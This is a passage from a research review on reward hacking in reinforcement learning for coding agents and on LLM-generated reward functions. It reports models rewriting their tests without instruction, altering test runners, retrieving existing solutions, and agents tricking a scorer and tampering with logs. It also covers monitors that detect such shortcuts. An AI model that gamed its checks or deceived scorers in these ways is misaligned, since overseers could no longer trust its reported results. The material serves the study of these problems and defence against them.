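With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix passed the tests on 22.4% of the tasks. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure averaged 57.8% over three runs. Such a patch can still be a valid fix, so Rajan also counted only the tasks where the difference appeared on an input that the bug report described, which lowered the figures to 8.2% and 21.8%. The attacker also saw part of the reference fix, which a policy in training wouldn't. Without it, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell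 from 57.8% to 32.0%.

When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the reference fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" were that same fix, perhaps because the model had memorised it or because the shortest patch that passes is often the real one. An audit that counted every passing attack as an exploit, without comparing it with the reference fix, would have overstated how often the tests can be passed without solving the task.

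An attack can find wrong patches that pass the tests, but a policy in training may never produce them. Rajan therefore also examined 5,016 recorded attempts that had been used to fine-tune a coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B. The developers had kept these attempts because their patches passed the tests. Of 873 patches that differed from the reference fix, 19.4% gave a different result on a case described in the bug report. A model reviewer judged most of these differences harmless, such as changes in ordering or formatting, but classed 6.9% of the 873 patches as wrong fixes. When a second model also reviewed the patches, both models judged 6.4% wrong, and at least one judged 10.5% wrong. The same method gave a wrong-fix rate of 5.4% in another training set, R2E-Gym, and a stricter version gave 2.3% in a third, Open-SWE-Traces.

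These percentages are shares of passing patches, so the comparable figure in the worked example is the 18% of passes that are wrong when the policy solves 20% of tasks. They suggest that most rewards in these datasets went to working code. However, models made all the final judgements, and nobody checked them by hand. The results also depend heavily on the standard of proof. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 that had passed (0.9%), while another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts. The two audits used different attempts and different rules for confirming an error.

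Rajan's attempt to repair weak tests provides direct evidence about the reliability of generated tests. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote new tests to block the exploits, but 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result (61.9%) failed on the reference fix, so they would have rejected a correct solution. A language model then judged whether the new tests blocked the exploits they targeted. It answered yes in 61 cases that could be checked by running the code, and 31 of those answers were correct. In one run, it reported that seven of eight tasks were repaired, but execution confirmed only one. Rajan later used execution to check every repair and obtained working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes identified in the SWE-agent-LM data.

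### Training on weak tests

Zhang ran a controlled experiment to measure how much such false positives harm training. The experiment trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 short Python exercises from the MBPP dataset. One set of runs used the original tests as the reward, about three per exercise. The other used about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Both sets had the same exercises, random seeds and amount of training. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance, which ruled out choosing a favourable measure afterwards.

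After 400 steps of GRPO, the model trained on the larger suite was ahead by only 0.20 percentage points on held-out exercises. The upper limit of the 95% interval was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set beforehand. Two other small models gave similar results.

A lot of faulty code still passed the original tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 attempts that passed them but failed the larger suite, and confirmed a real fault in 47.57%. Some of the others were correct programs that failed because of faults in the generated tests. The original tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points, with no corresponding change in held-out ability.

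False positives were as common in the first few steps as later on, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. The policy seems to have kept making its existing mistakes, some of which happened to pass, instead of learning to search for gaps in the tests. A run with twice as many steps didn't change this.

The mistakes were also predictable. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 answers to each exercise and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. Exercises with higher counts tended to produce more false positives later, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Someone preparing a dataset could use the same check to find the exercises that most need better tests.

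This result is reassuring for small models on short exercises, and Zhang doesn't claim that it holds beyond that scale. Zhang and colleagues saw a larger gain from their more varied tests when they used a model about twenty times larger and harder contest problems. Their tests may also have changed the rate of false negatives, so the gain can't be attributed to fewer false positives alone. A more capable policy may also be better at finding the remaining gaps in the tests.

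### Removing faulty tasks before training

The Qwen team's June 2026 study, *The Verification Horizon*, tries to remove unreliable tasks before the policy sees them. It separates instruction clarity (whether the description says enough for someone to do the work) from instruction-test alignment (whether the tests check what the description asks for). For example, a task fails on clarity if its instructions depend on a private chat discussion. A clearly described task can still fail on alignment if its tests require a spelling mistake from the original code.

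A language-model judge rates each task on both dimensions. The judge is an agent that can open files, run commands and read the tests, and some versions also see the reference fix. Measured against human labels, its best F1 score was 94.7% for clarity but only 81.2% for alignment, which requires working out from the code what the tests cover. Seeing the reference fix made the judge more accurate on alignment and slightly less accurate on clarity.

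The judge also rated a much larger share of tasks as poor among those the policy never solved than among those it usually solved, so some tasks that look difficult are actually faulty. This complicates the common practice of selecting hard problems for training, because a low solve rate can mean that the tests reject correct work. According to the worked example, false positives should also do the most damage on tasks with low solve rates.

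Training on the filtered tasks improved an internal Qwen-Turbo model on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, while its performance on SWE-bench Verified stayed about the same. This supports filtering, although the judge still misclassifies many tasks. Filtering can't stop a policy from finding a shortcut on a well-designed task.

### Interfering with the tests

A weak test accepts wrong code that may be an honest attempt. With interference, the policy changes the checking process or bypasses the work, for example by altering the tests, altering the program that runs them or finding a copy of the solution. More tests make it harder for wrong code to pass by accident, but they don't help if the policy can rewrite them. Code that recognises the tested inputs and returns stored answers falls between the two, because it bypasses the work but leaves the tests intact and would fail on new inputs.

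Most false positives in Zhang's experiment were there from the start and didn't increase. Interference with the tests can develop very differently. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, permission to change the code that tested their answers, but never told them to use it. The models had to solve medium and hard programming problems, and a program that passed every test earned most of the reward.

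From the first training steps, both models tried to rewrite the tests, but failed because their own programs couldn't pass the new versions. From about step 10 they mostly tried to solve the problems properly, with little success. After about step 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, this time so that any program would pass, and this behavior soon dominated training. The same sequence occurred with five random seeds for each model.

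Wu and Tang suspected that the models went back to rewriting the tests because honest attempts earned too little reward. To check, they made the problems easier. The 4-billion-parameter model, Phi-4-mini, then kept solving them honestly, but the weaker Llama-3.2-3B still switched to rewriting. They also limited how many correct answers could contribute to each training update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models switched.

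The setup makes interference unusually easy, and Wu and Tang don't claim that real training systems commonly allow it. Restricting access to the tests would be the obvious fix. The experiment does show that a small model can learn to tamper without any instruction, and is more likely to when honest attempts rarely earn a reward. Very hard tasks therefore carry two risks: accidental passes make up a larger share of the reward, and a policy has more to gain from interference.

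### Which shortcuts led to success

Production systems leave subtler ways to pass the tests without solving the task. The Qwen team had already removed later commits from each project's history, because these could reveal the fix, and had disabled network access for tasks that didn't need it. They then reviewed Qwen-Turbo's behaviour in its attempts at training tasks. The table shows how often each class of behaviour occurred and how often attempts containing it passed. The pass rate over all attempts was 59.99%.

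| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate with this behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Altering the expected test results | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Altering the program that runs the tests | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
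| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% |

The team concludes that securing the environment had reduced the benefit of the first five behaviours, since attempts containing them passed less often than average. Retrieving an existing solution was rare but raised the pass rate by more than 12 points. By the table's figures, it occurred in about 5% of all passing attempts.

The table doesn't account for task difficulty, which weakens the comparison. An agent may tamper with tests mainly when it is stuck, in which case the pass rate would be low even if tampering helped. The correlations are also small, between −0.113 and 0.054. The table is better evidence that shortcuts remained common after the environment was secured than it is of how much each shortcut helped.

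### Monitoring the policy's behaviour

To discourage these shortcuts, the team trained another version of Qwen-Turbo with a monitor. The monitor reads the full record of an attempt, including commands, network access and edited files, and looks for known patterns such as a search for the original pull request. When it finds one, the training algorithm applies a penalty. After each stage of training, an agent reviews a sample of new attempts, and recurring shortcuts are added to the list of patterns.

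The table gives the average results on three versions of SWE-bench for training with and without the monitor. The study calls a pass "clean" if the monitor found nothing suspicious and "hacked" if it did. The total is the sum of the two.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean resolved rate | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Hacked resolved rate | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Total pass rate | 68.79% | 61.09% |
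| All attempts flagged by the monitor, passing or not | 37.76% | 1.31% |

The study's introduction credits these results to the filter and the monitor together. But the results come from comparing training with and without the monitor, so they don't measure how much the filter contributed.

The total pass rate fell by almost 8 points, as one would expect if the monitor had removed passes obtained through shortcuts. Without the monitor, more than 40% of all passes involved a suspicious shortcut. The 20-point gain in clean passes suggests that the policy could solve many of those tasks by ordinary work once shortcuts were no longer rewarded. Part of the gain comes from avoiding a decline, because clean performance in the unmonitored run dropped sharply late in training. The total pass rate could stay high during that drop, so test results alone would not have revealed it.

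The main weakness is that the same monitor shaped the training and determined which passes counted as hacks. If the policy learned a shortcut that the monitor didn't recognise, its passes would count as clean. The hacked resolved rate of 0.56% therefore includes only the hacks that the monitor detected. Regularly updating the list of patterns reduces this problem, but an independent check of the passing patches would give stronger evidence.

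Obvious interference may be fairly easy to detect. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language-model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous reward hacking, and that extra hidden tests added little. They also observed explicit hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Honest-looking errors are harder to detect. When Zhang asked two frontier models to assess their own incorrect programs that had passed weak tests, the models were poor at recognising the errors. A monitor may therefore catch a policy that alters its tests and still miss one that writes a plausible but incorrect program.

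### When hacking spreads to other tasks

A policy that learns to exploit one set of tests may behave differently elsewhere. To study this, researchers need to know for certain when a model has cheated. Rajan lists several environments built so that they can, including CATCH (2026), a testbed for reward hacking in coding, and Countdown-Code.

In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026), a model writes code to solve a mathematical puzzle. The tests supply the proxy reward and a separate mathematical check supplies the true reward, so any difference between them reveals a hack. Khalifa and Khan found that models could learn to hack before reinforcement learning began, when as little as 1% of the supervised fine-tuning examples contained hacks. The behaviour resurfaced during reinforcement learning, and further training strengthened it and spread it to other kinds of task.

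This finding makes Rajan's audit more worrying, since wrong fixes made up more than 1% of all three training sets. But the two figures measure different things, because Khalifa and Khan's examples contained deliberate exploits, whereas many of the wrong fixes Rajan found were incomplete repairs. A model trained on incomplete repairs may learn to write careless fixes without learning to exploit the tests.

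Whether reward hacking spreads to new problems also varies between models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning models on one set of exploits and testing them on others. After fine-tuning, models in OpenAI's GPT-OSS family hacked the new problems more often, whether or not the prompt asked them to. Qwen models did so only when asked.

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported such an effect in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), which Rajan cites as evidence that hacking learned in production coding environments leads to broader misalignment. Earlier that year, Taylor and colleagues had reported that hacking harmless tasks could have a similar effect. Wu and Tang, citing MacDiarmid and colleagues and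 two older papers, describe a possible progression from gaming a score to deception that persists after training.

This may not apply to ordinary training. Wu and Tang place the work of MacDiarmid and colleagues in a line of research that deliberately makes hacking possible in order to study it, so we can't infer from it how often the same thing would happen by accident. Zhang raises the possibility that the effect depends on the model having learned behaviour that amounts to cheating, and a program that passes because the tests are weak usually involves no cheating. Zhang's experiment didn't test for misalignment, so we still don't know whether accidental false positives have the same effect.

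One proposed way to keep reward hacking from leading to other bad behaviour (emergent misalignment) is to teach the model beforehand that exploiting tests is compatible with good behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried this by training a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented hacking this way, then applying reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and known loopholes. A control version of the environment had the loopholes closed, to separate the effect of hacking from that of reinforcement learning in general. The documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment, which suggests that a belief taught through documents may be too shallow to survive later training. The experiment is related to the work of MacDiarmid and colleagues but isn't a direct replication.

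Outside such experiments, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026 to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face over several days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe this in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report published by the evaluation organisation METR. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym, a scored test, and then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats, including by attempting to tamper with logs.

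## Reward functions written and evolved by a language model

Tests work for computer programs, but a robot learning to turn an object in its hand needs a shaped reward. Engineers usually write this reward by hand and revise it when the trained policy does something unwanted. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal. A language model that writes code can take over much of this work, but there must be a way to determine which of two reward functions is better.

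### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated the choice of a reward function as a search problem. A fitness function, F, measures how well an agent does over its lifetime, and the best reward function is the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

r* = argmaxᵣ E[ F(h) ]

Here h is the history of an agent that learns only from the reward function r, and E is the average over chance and the environments the agent might face. The designer uses F to compare the results.

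Using F itself as the reward seems the obvious choice, but it often isn't the best one. In one experiment, an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every step on which it isn't hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

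| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry almost all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, being thirsty lowers the reward by 0.04 per step, although F ignores thirst. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one had a penalty of this kind. The size of the penalty also mattered, because under some reward functions the agent spent far more time not thirsty but achieved lower fitness.

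In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which food appeared in boxes only from halfway through the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions favoured opening boxes even while they were empty, so the agent already knew how to reach and open them when the food arrived.

Ma and colleagues adapted this problem to reward programs. In their version, F scores the trained policy instead of the agent's whole lifetime, and the aim is to find the program R that maximises F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy the learning algorithm produces from R. Evaluating one candidate therefore takes a full training run, which makes trying every program impractical.

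### Searching within a template

Earlier researchers kept the search manageable by fixing the form of the reward. An engineer chose the terms of a weighted sum, and a computer searched for the weights. *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (2018) used this approach to teach robots to navigate. The search starts with random sets of weights between 0 and 1, trains an agent with each set and scores the agents on the true objective. An optimisation algorithm then uses the scores to propose new weights.

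*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) applied the method to four simulated movement tasks. On a humanoid task, searching over the reward improved the result by 489% compared with tuning the learning algorithm's settings. The choice of weights evidently matters a lot, but this kind of search can't add a term the engineer left out.

Ma and colleagues say that early evolutionary methods searched only over parameters within templates. This description seems too narrow for *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010). Genetic programming changes and recombines whole programs, so it can alter the form of a reward as well as its weights. However, its changes are largely random, whereas a language model can use variable names and a task description to guess which changes make sense.

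In Language to Rewards (2023), as Ma and colleagues describe it, a language model first fills in a template that describes the desired motion. A model then translates the completed template into calls to reward functions that people have written in advance. For a running humanoid, one such program had three calls, which set a torso height, a speed and a direction. Text2Reward, from the same year, had a language model write free-form reward code from a description of the goal and the environment. In its basic form, it wrote the reward in one pass, without feedback on how a policy trained on it would behave.

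### How Eureka searches

Eureka also lets the model write free-form code, but adds a search that uses the results of training. One run works as follows:

1. A script extracts the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the robot observes, such as joint angles and object positions, and leaves out any existing reward. GPT-4 receives this code, a short description of the task and some general advice on writing rewards.
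2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently. Each must return the total reward and a list of its separate components.
3. The computer trains a policy with each program that runs, using PPO, and scores the policy with F.
4. The search keeps the program with the highest score. A script reports the values of F and of each reward component at regular points during training.
5. GPT-4 reads the best program and this report, and writes 16 new programs.

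The search generates 16 reward programs in each of five rounds and returns the best program from any round. Ma and colleagues ran the search five times from scratch for each task, in case one run got stuck with a poor design. This produced 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 reward programs per task and nearly as many training runs, since the search skips training only for programs that fail to execute. Training on this scale was feasible because the simulator runs many copies of the environment in parallel on graphics processors.

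Writing 16 programs at once also makes it unlikely that none of them will run. If each program independently had a 70% chance of failing to run, the chance of all 16 failing would be 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.3%. In practice, every task had at least one working program in the first round.

The report gives GPT-4 the values of the reward's components as well as the policy's score on F. A policy can score badly because one component never changes or because another is so large that it outweighs the rest, and the component values distinguish these cases where the score alone can't. GPT-4's instructions are therefore to rescale, rewrite or remove a component that stays nearly constant, to rescale one that is much larger than the others, and to start again if the success rate stays near zero.

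### Editing a reward for turning an object

Ma and colleagues illustrate the edits with a reward for a robot hand that must turn an object to a target orientation. The original program adds a rotation reward to a distance term, and the table lists the changes to it.

| Kind of edit | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a parameter | exp(−20 × rotation error) | exp(−30 × rotation error) | An error of 0.1 earns 0.05 instead of 0.14, so the hand has to be more precise |
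| Changing a formula | distance from fingertip to object | exp(−10 × distance), limited to the range 0 to 1 | The reward now rises as the finger approaches the object |
| Adding a component | none | a penalty when the object spins faster than 0.5 | Meant to keep the movement steady |

The new total is 0.5 × rotation reward + 0.3 × distance reward − 0.2 × spin penalty.

The new formula corrects a serious mistake. The earlier version added the distance between the fingers and the object to the reward, so the hand received more reward for keeping its fingers away. A search over weights between 0 and 1 could have reduced this term to zero but couldn't have reversed its sign.

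The added component also has a mistake, because its penalty shrinks as the spinning speed rises further above the threshold. The penalty there is exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)), which is close to 1 just above a speed of 0.5 but only 0.007 at 1.5.

The same error appears in a recorded run on this task. The first program contained only a rotation reward, and its best policy reached 9.29 consecutive successes. GPT-4 judged from the report that the rotation reward was working and added a penalty for speeds above 5, again using a formula whose value shrinks as the speed rises. The score rose to 10.43. Part of this gain could be chance, since the search trains only one policy per candidate. The score also doesn't establish whether the new component works as labeled.

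The component report was more clearly useful for a humanoid that had to run. During training, the velocity reward rose from about 1 to over 200, while the posture reward stayed at about 3.3. GPT-4 wrote that the posture reward was having little effect, rescaled both terms and added an energy cost. The score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

### Comparison with expert rewards

The main experiment covered 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine came with the Isaac Gym simulator, including balancing a pole on a cart, opening a cabinet and making a four-legged robot follow a target velocity. The other twenty came from Dexterity, a benchmark in which two robot hands pass objects, open bottles or stack blocks. For comparison, Ma and colleagues trained some policies on rewards the tasks' creators had written and others directly on F.

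After the search, Eureka trained five new policies with each final reward, checked each policy at ten points during training, and averaged the five policies' best scores. It kept PPO settings that earlier researchers had tuned for the expert rewards, which should have favoured the experts. But it used F both to select its own reward from hundreds of candidates and to grade the final policies, so the fairness of the comparison also depends on how much searching the experts had done.

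Eureka's rewards beat the expert rewards on 83% of tasks, according to the paper's summary. In the detailed results, they matched or beat the expert rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks, or 24 of 29. This is a slightly weaker result because it includes ties.

Ma and colleagues also report an average normalised improvement of 52%. They calculated it from this score:

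normalised score = (Eureka − F-trained) / |expert − F-trained|

Each term is the fitness of a policy trained with that reward. A score of 0 means that Eureka's reward did as well as training on F, and a score of 1 means that it matched the expert reward. If training on F gives a fitness of 2, the expert reward gives 6 and Eureka's reward gives 8, the score is (8 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 1.5.

The score becomes very large when the expert reward is hardly better than F. One of Eureka's rewards for opening the cabinet scored 11.98. Ma and colleagues therefore limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. This stops a few tasks from dominating the average, but it hides how far any reward fell below F. The 52% is best read as a summary of this set of tasks, and it doesn't mean that robots succeeded 52% more often.

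Language to Rewards did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but much worse on tasks with many joints. It had the advantage of using parts of the expert rewards, but Ma and colleagues had to write its templates themselves, and it had only 16 programs per run with no later rounds. Eureka was already ahead after its first 16 programs, so free-form code seems to account for part of the difference.

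Eureka performed worse with GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, but still matched or exceeded the expert rewards on most Isaac Gym tasks. In a different simulator, MuJoCo, a humanoid trained with GPT-4's reward had a forward speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the official reward. Apart from a preliminary test in which a real robot learned to hop, all the evidence comes from simulation.

### What the search and the feedback contribute

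On average, Eureka's first-round rewards were worse than the expert ones, but those from later rounds were better. More rounds mean more programs, so the improvement could come just from more attempts. To test this, Ma and colleagues compared two rounds of 16 programs each with a single round of 32. The two rounds did better on both benchmarks, which suggests that revising a good program helps more than writing another from scratch.

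The Eureka paper concludes that evolution is indispensable to the method's final performance, but its experiment doesn't establish this. A full run uses 80 programs, and the paper doesn't compare it with 80 programs generated without evolution. Evolution's advantage could grow or shrink over the remaining rounds.

Another experiment removed the component values from the report and left only F. The average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on tasks with more variables. This fits the idea that component values help GPT-4 find the part of a reward that needs changing. For this test, Ma and colleagues averaged over the restarts instead of taking the best one, so the 28.6% measures the effect on a typical run. Someone who runs the search five times and keeps only the best result could see a smaller loss.

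### Are the rewards new?

GPT-4 might have reproduced rewards from its training data. Both benchmarks appeared around or after the model's knowledge cut-off of September 2021, but researchers had used many of the Isaac Gym tasks in other simulators for years. To check for this, Ma and colleagues calculated Eureka's reward and the expert reward for every step of a training run and measured the correlation between them.

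Most correlations were weak, and they tended to be weaker on harder tasks. A few were negative even though Eureka's reward worked better, including −0.30 for the cabinet reward that scored 11.98. GPT-4 was clearly not copying the expert formulas, but weak correlation doesn't necessarily mean a new strategy, because two quite different formulas can favour the same behaviour. For instance, adding potential-based shaping terms can change the reward at every step without changing the best policy.

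Ma and colleagues suggest that the negatively correlated rewards reveal counterintuitive design principles, but at least one looks more like an accident. A program for the object-turning task, with a correlation of −0.26, has a line commented as keeping a measure of rotation between 0 and 1, but the line allows negative values. The program can therefore give an object half a turn from its target the same rotation reward as one exactly on target. Policies trained with it still scored 1.45 on the normalised scale, and the search had no other basis for judging the program.

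### Spinning a pen

Ma and colleagues also tried a task with no expert reward, spinning a pen with a simulated five-fingered hand. They used Eureka to write a reward for turning the pen to random orientations and trained a policy on it. They then continued training with the same reward on a fixed sequence of orientations that makes up one spin. The resulting policy spun the pen many times in a row.

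Neither the policy from the first stage nor one trained on the spinning sequence from the start completed a single spin. So the reward was not enough without the two-stage training, and people designed both that training and the sequence of targets. Ma and colleagues describe pen spinning as beyond manual reward engineering, but they didn't test a hand-written reward with the same two stages.

### People still choose the goal

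With Eureka, a person no longer has to revise the reward after each training run. Whether it also replaces human feedback depends on where the fitness function F comes from. In all 29 tasks, F came from the benchmark, so people had chosen the measures that the search treats as correct. For example, opening the cabinet succeeds when the drawer's position exceeds 0.39, placing an object in a bucket succeeds when the two are within 0.2 of each other, and the running humanoid's fitness is the distance it gains at each step.

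In one benchmark task, DoorOpenInward, the fitness function F contradicts the task description. The description asks for an open door to be closed, but F counts a success when a measured distance at the door handles exceeds 0.5, which indicates an open door. GPT-4 reads the description, but the search selects rewards by F, so it keeps whichever reward leads to an open door.

Eureka therefore automates reward shaping for a goal it is given. This can save an engineer a lot of work when a task has a clear measure of success, but it can't replace the human comparisons that supply the goal in RLHF.

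Human knowledge of the task can also help with reward shaping. On several Dexterity tasks, Ma and colleagues replaced the first round of the search with the expert reward, and the search then produced better results than either the expert reward or ordinary Eureka. For pouring from a kettle, the expert reward gave a success rate of 11%, and the best revision after one step gave 91%. GPT-4 kept the same variables but changed their scales and weights. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at identifying which variables matter but less good at combining them.

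### Written feedback in place of F

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may fail to capture what people want, or may not exist. In those cases, they let a person watch the trained policy and write the feedback that GPT-4 receives. They tested this on the humanoid, with one reward program per round.

The first policy moved forward in squat jumps, so the person asked for running. The next alternated its legs but kept its torso very low. When the person asked for upright running, the robot hopped on one foot. GPT-4 then revised the reward to encourage using both legs but dropped an earlier penalty for a low torso, which the person had to ask it to restore. The process took four short comments in everyday language, far fewer than the tens of thousands of ranked prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, though the goal here was a single behaviour.

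Twenty students who weren't involved in the research then watched two videos in random order, one of this policy and one of the best policy from ordinary Eureka. A large majority preferred the policy trained with human feedback even though it ran slightly slower, which supports the concern about F. But the study compared only two policies on one task, so it can't show how reliable written feedback is.

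Watching the behaviour can also miss errors in the reward code. From the second round onwards, the reward included a penalty labelled as applying when both feet were off the ground. The penalty checks positions 54 and 55 in the list of observations (counting from 0), but the environment's code puts joint forces there, and the force sensor readings start at position 75. The policy improved anyway, so a person who saw only the videos would have had little reason to suspect the mistake.

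Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) developed a related method, In-Context Preference Learning, which uses human feedback on videos of the trained policies to guide the next set of reward functions. In a test with synthetic preferences, it clearly outperformed methods that learn a reward from preferences alone. Human attention still limits how many reward functions such a search can test. Ordinary Eureka can test 400 reward programs on a task because F scores the policies automatically, but the person guiding the humanoid saw the results of only a handful.

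## The cost and the errors of searching for reward code

Comparing the best of Eureka's 400 reward programs with a single hand-written reward gives the search a large advantage, even if the language model writes no better than an engineer. If all 401 designs came from the same distribution of quality, the engineer's would have a 1 in 401 chance of being the best, so the search would win 99.75% of the time. Ma and colleagues trained new policies with the winning reward, which guards against a lucky training run but doesn't remove this advantage.

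Engineers also try several versions, usually without recording how many. A fair comparison gives each side the same number of training runs, or reports how much computation the search used alongside the result. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of search methods by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, a typical search trained 40 policies. On two tasks with simulated humanoids, 93 searches took about 2,200 hours on H200 graphics processors (GPUs), or roughly 24 hours each. Across the whole study, searches averaged about 130 language-model calls and 1.5 million tokens.

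### Dropping weak rewards early

A search can avoid much of that computation by stopping training runs that are clearly failing. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of which runs to continue as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who must try each of several slot machines often enough to find the best one while wasting as few coins as possible on the rest. Each candidate reward has its own partly trained policy. The algorithm repeatedly picks a candidate, trains its policy for about a hundredth of a full run and scores the policy on the task reward, which serves as the fitness function F.

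With 16 candidates, training every policy to the end would take 1,600 of these short turns. Giving each candidate ten turns takes 160, so even a budget of five full runs, or 500 turns, would leave 340 for the most promising candidates.

The danger is that a reward may lead early and then level off. D³RB, the selection rule that worked best, tracks each candidate's regret, which is the total amount by which its policy has fallen short of the best achievable performance over its turns. The rule tries to keep these totals equal, so a weak candidate, whose total rises quickly, gets few further turns. The proof that this is efficient assumes that one candidate leads throughout, so it does not cover a reward that starts slowly and wins in the end.

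Zhang, Hong and colleagues tested ORSO on six simulated tasks with budgets of 5, 10 and 15 full training runs. At the largest budget, ORSO achieved a task reward 56% higher than a naive search that trained each candidate to the end. With at least 10 runs, it also did better on average than the hand-written rewards. ORSO matched the hand-written rewards about as fast as a naive search spread over up to eight GPUs, although these times are estimates. Even simple bandit rules clearly beat the naive search, so most of the benefit may come from not training poor candidates to the end.

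Another way to reduce training is to screen the rewards first. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that move through crowds. Simple rules rank a set of recorded journeys by success, progress and collisions, and a candidate reward scores well if it ranks them in a similar order. This takes minutes on an ordinary processor. The language model revises the candidates using these scores, then refines them using results from training small policies. Only the last few rounds use full training.

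In crowds with randomised human behaviour, EvoNav's robot reached its goal in 93.2% of trials, compared with 89.4% for a hand-written reward and 86.7% for Eureka. However, it intruded on people's personal space more often, scoring 7.71 on that measure against 4.18 for the hand-written reward (lower is better). This may be partly because the screening rules don't cover personal space.

CARD, an earlier method, trains a policy on a new reward only if the reward ranks stored successful trajectories above stored failed ones. Such checks may save little training when the language model is good. During development, *A Bird's-Eye View* required each reward to give an expert policy a higher return than a random one. The check rejected none of about 600 candidates, so it was removed.

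### Reusing experience

A simulator step produces a state, an action and a next state. None of these depends on the reward code, so any number of reward functions can score the same recorded step. *LaRes* (2025) uses this to train several policies at once, each on a different reward function written by a language model. All the policies add to one store of experience, and *LaRes* computes every reward for each step in it. With eight reward functions, a million simulator steps give each policy a million steps to learn from, whereas collecting them separately would take eight million.

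The algorithm also favours promising policies when choosing which one acts next. At intervals, the language model rewrites the weaker rewards using the best one as a guide, and their policies restart from the best policy. The method reduces only the amount of simulation, since every policy still has to be updated. It also requires a learning algorithm that can learn from other policies' actions, which standard PPO can't do.

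Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, start training on each new candidate reward from a blend of the previous best policy and a random network. This shortens training but makes the new reward harder to judge, because part of the policy's skill comes from earlier rewards.

### Structure, weights and roles

Eureka leaves both the structure of a reward and its numerical weights to the language model. R* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) handles them separately. To change the structure, it keeps an archive of rewards and sometimes copies a component from one into another, without calling the language model. To set the weights, it has the model write small critic programs that compare two short stretches of behaviour, then fits the weights to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, as RLHF does with human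 choices.

Suppose a reward is w × speed − v × energy. Behaviour A has speed 2 and energy 3, while behaviour B has speed 1 and energy 1. With both weights at 1, A scores −1 and B scores 0. If the critics rank A above B, the weights must change so that 2w − 3v > w − v, which means w must be more than twice v. This correction doesn't require training a policy. But the critics are also a proxy, and may repeat an error already in the reward code.

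Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *R2E* that Eureka begins each round from the best reward of the previous round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. R2E keeps the five best rewards found so far and gives the language model three roles. The Explorer looks at two of the five and proposes terms that neither contains. The Guardian makes cautious changes to the best reward, such as rescaling a term that makes training unstable. The Evolver combines parts of two rewards. Each round has 16 candidates, and the Explorer writes more of them early in the search, while the other two roles write more later.

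Chang and colleagues compared R2E with three other searches on six Isaac Gym tasks, using the same language model throughout. Their scale is similar to the Eureka study's, with 0 for a sparse reward and 1 for the hand-written one. The last column of the table gives the average without the cabinet-opening task.

| Method | Average over six tasks | Average without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
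| REvolve | 1.97 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

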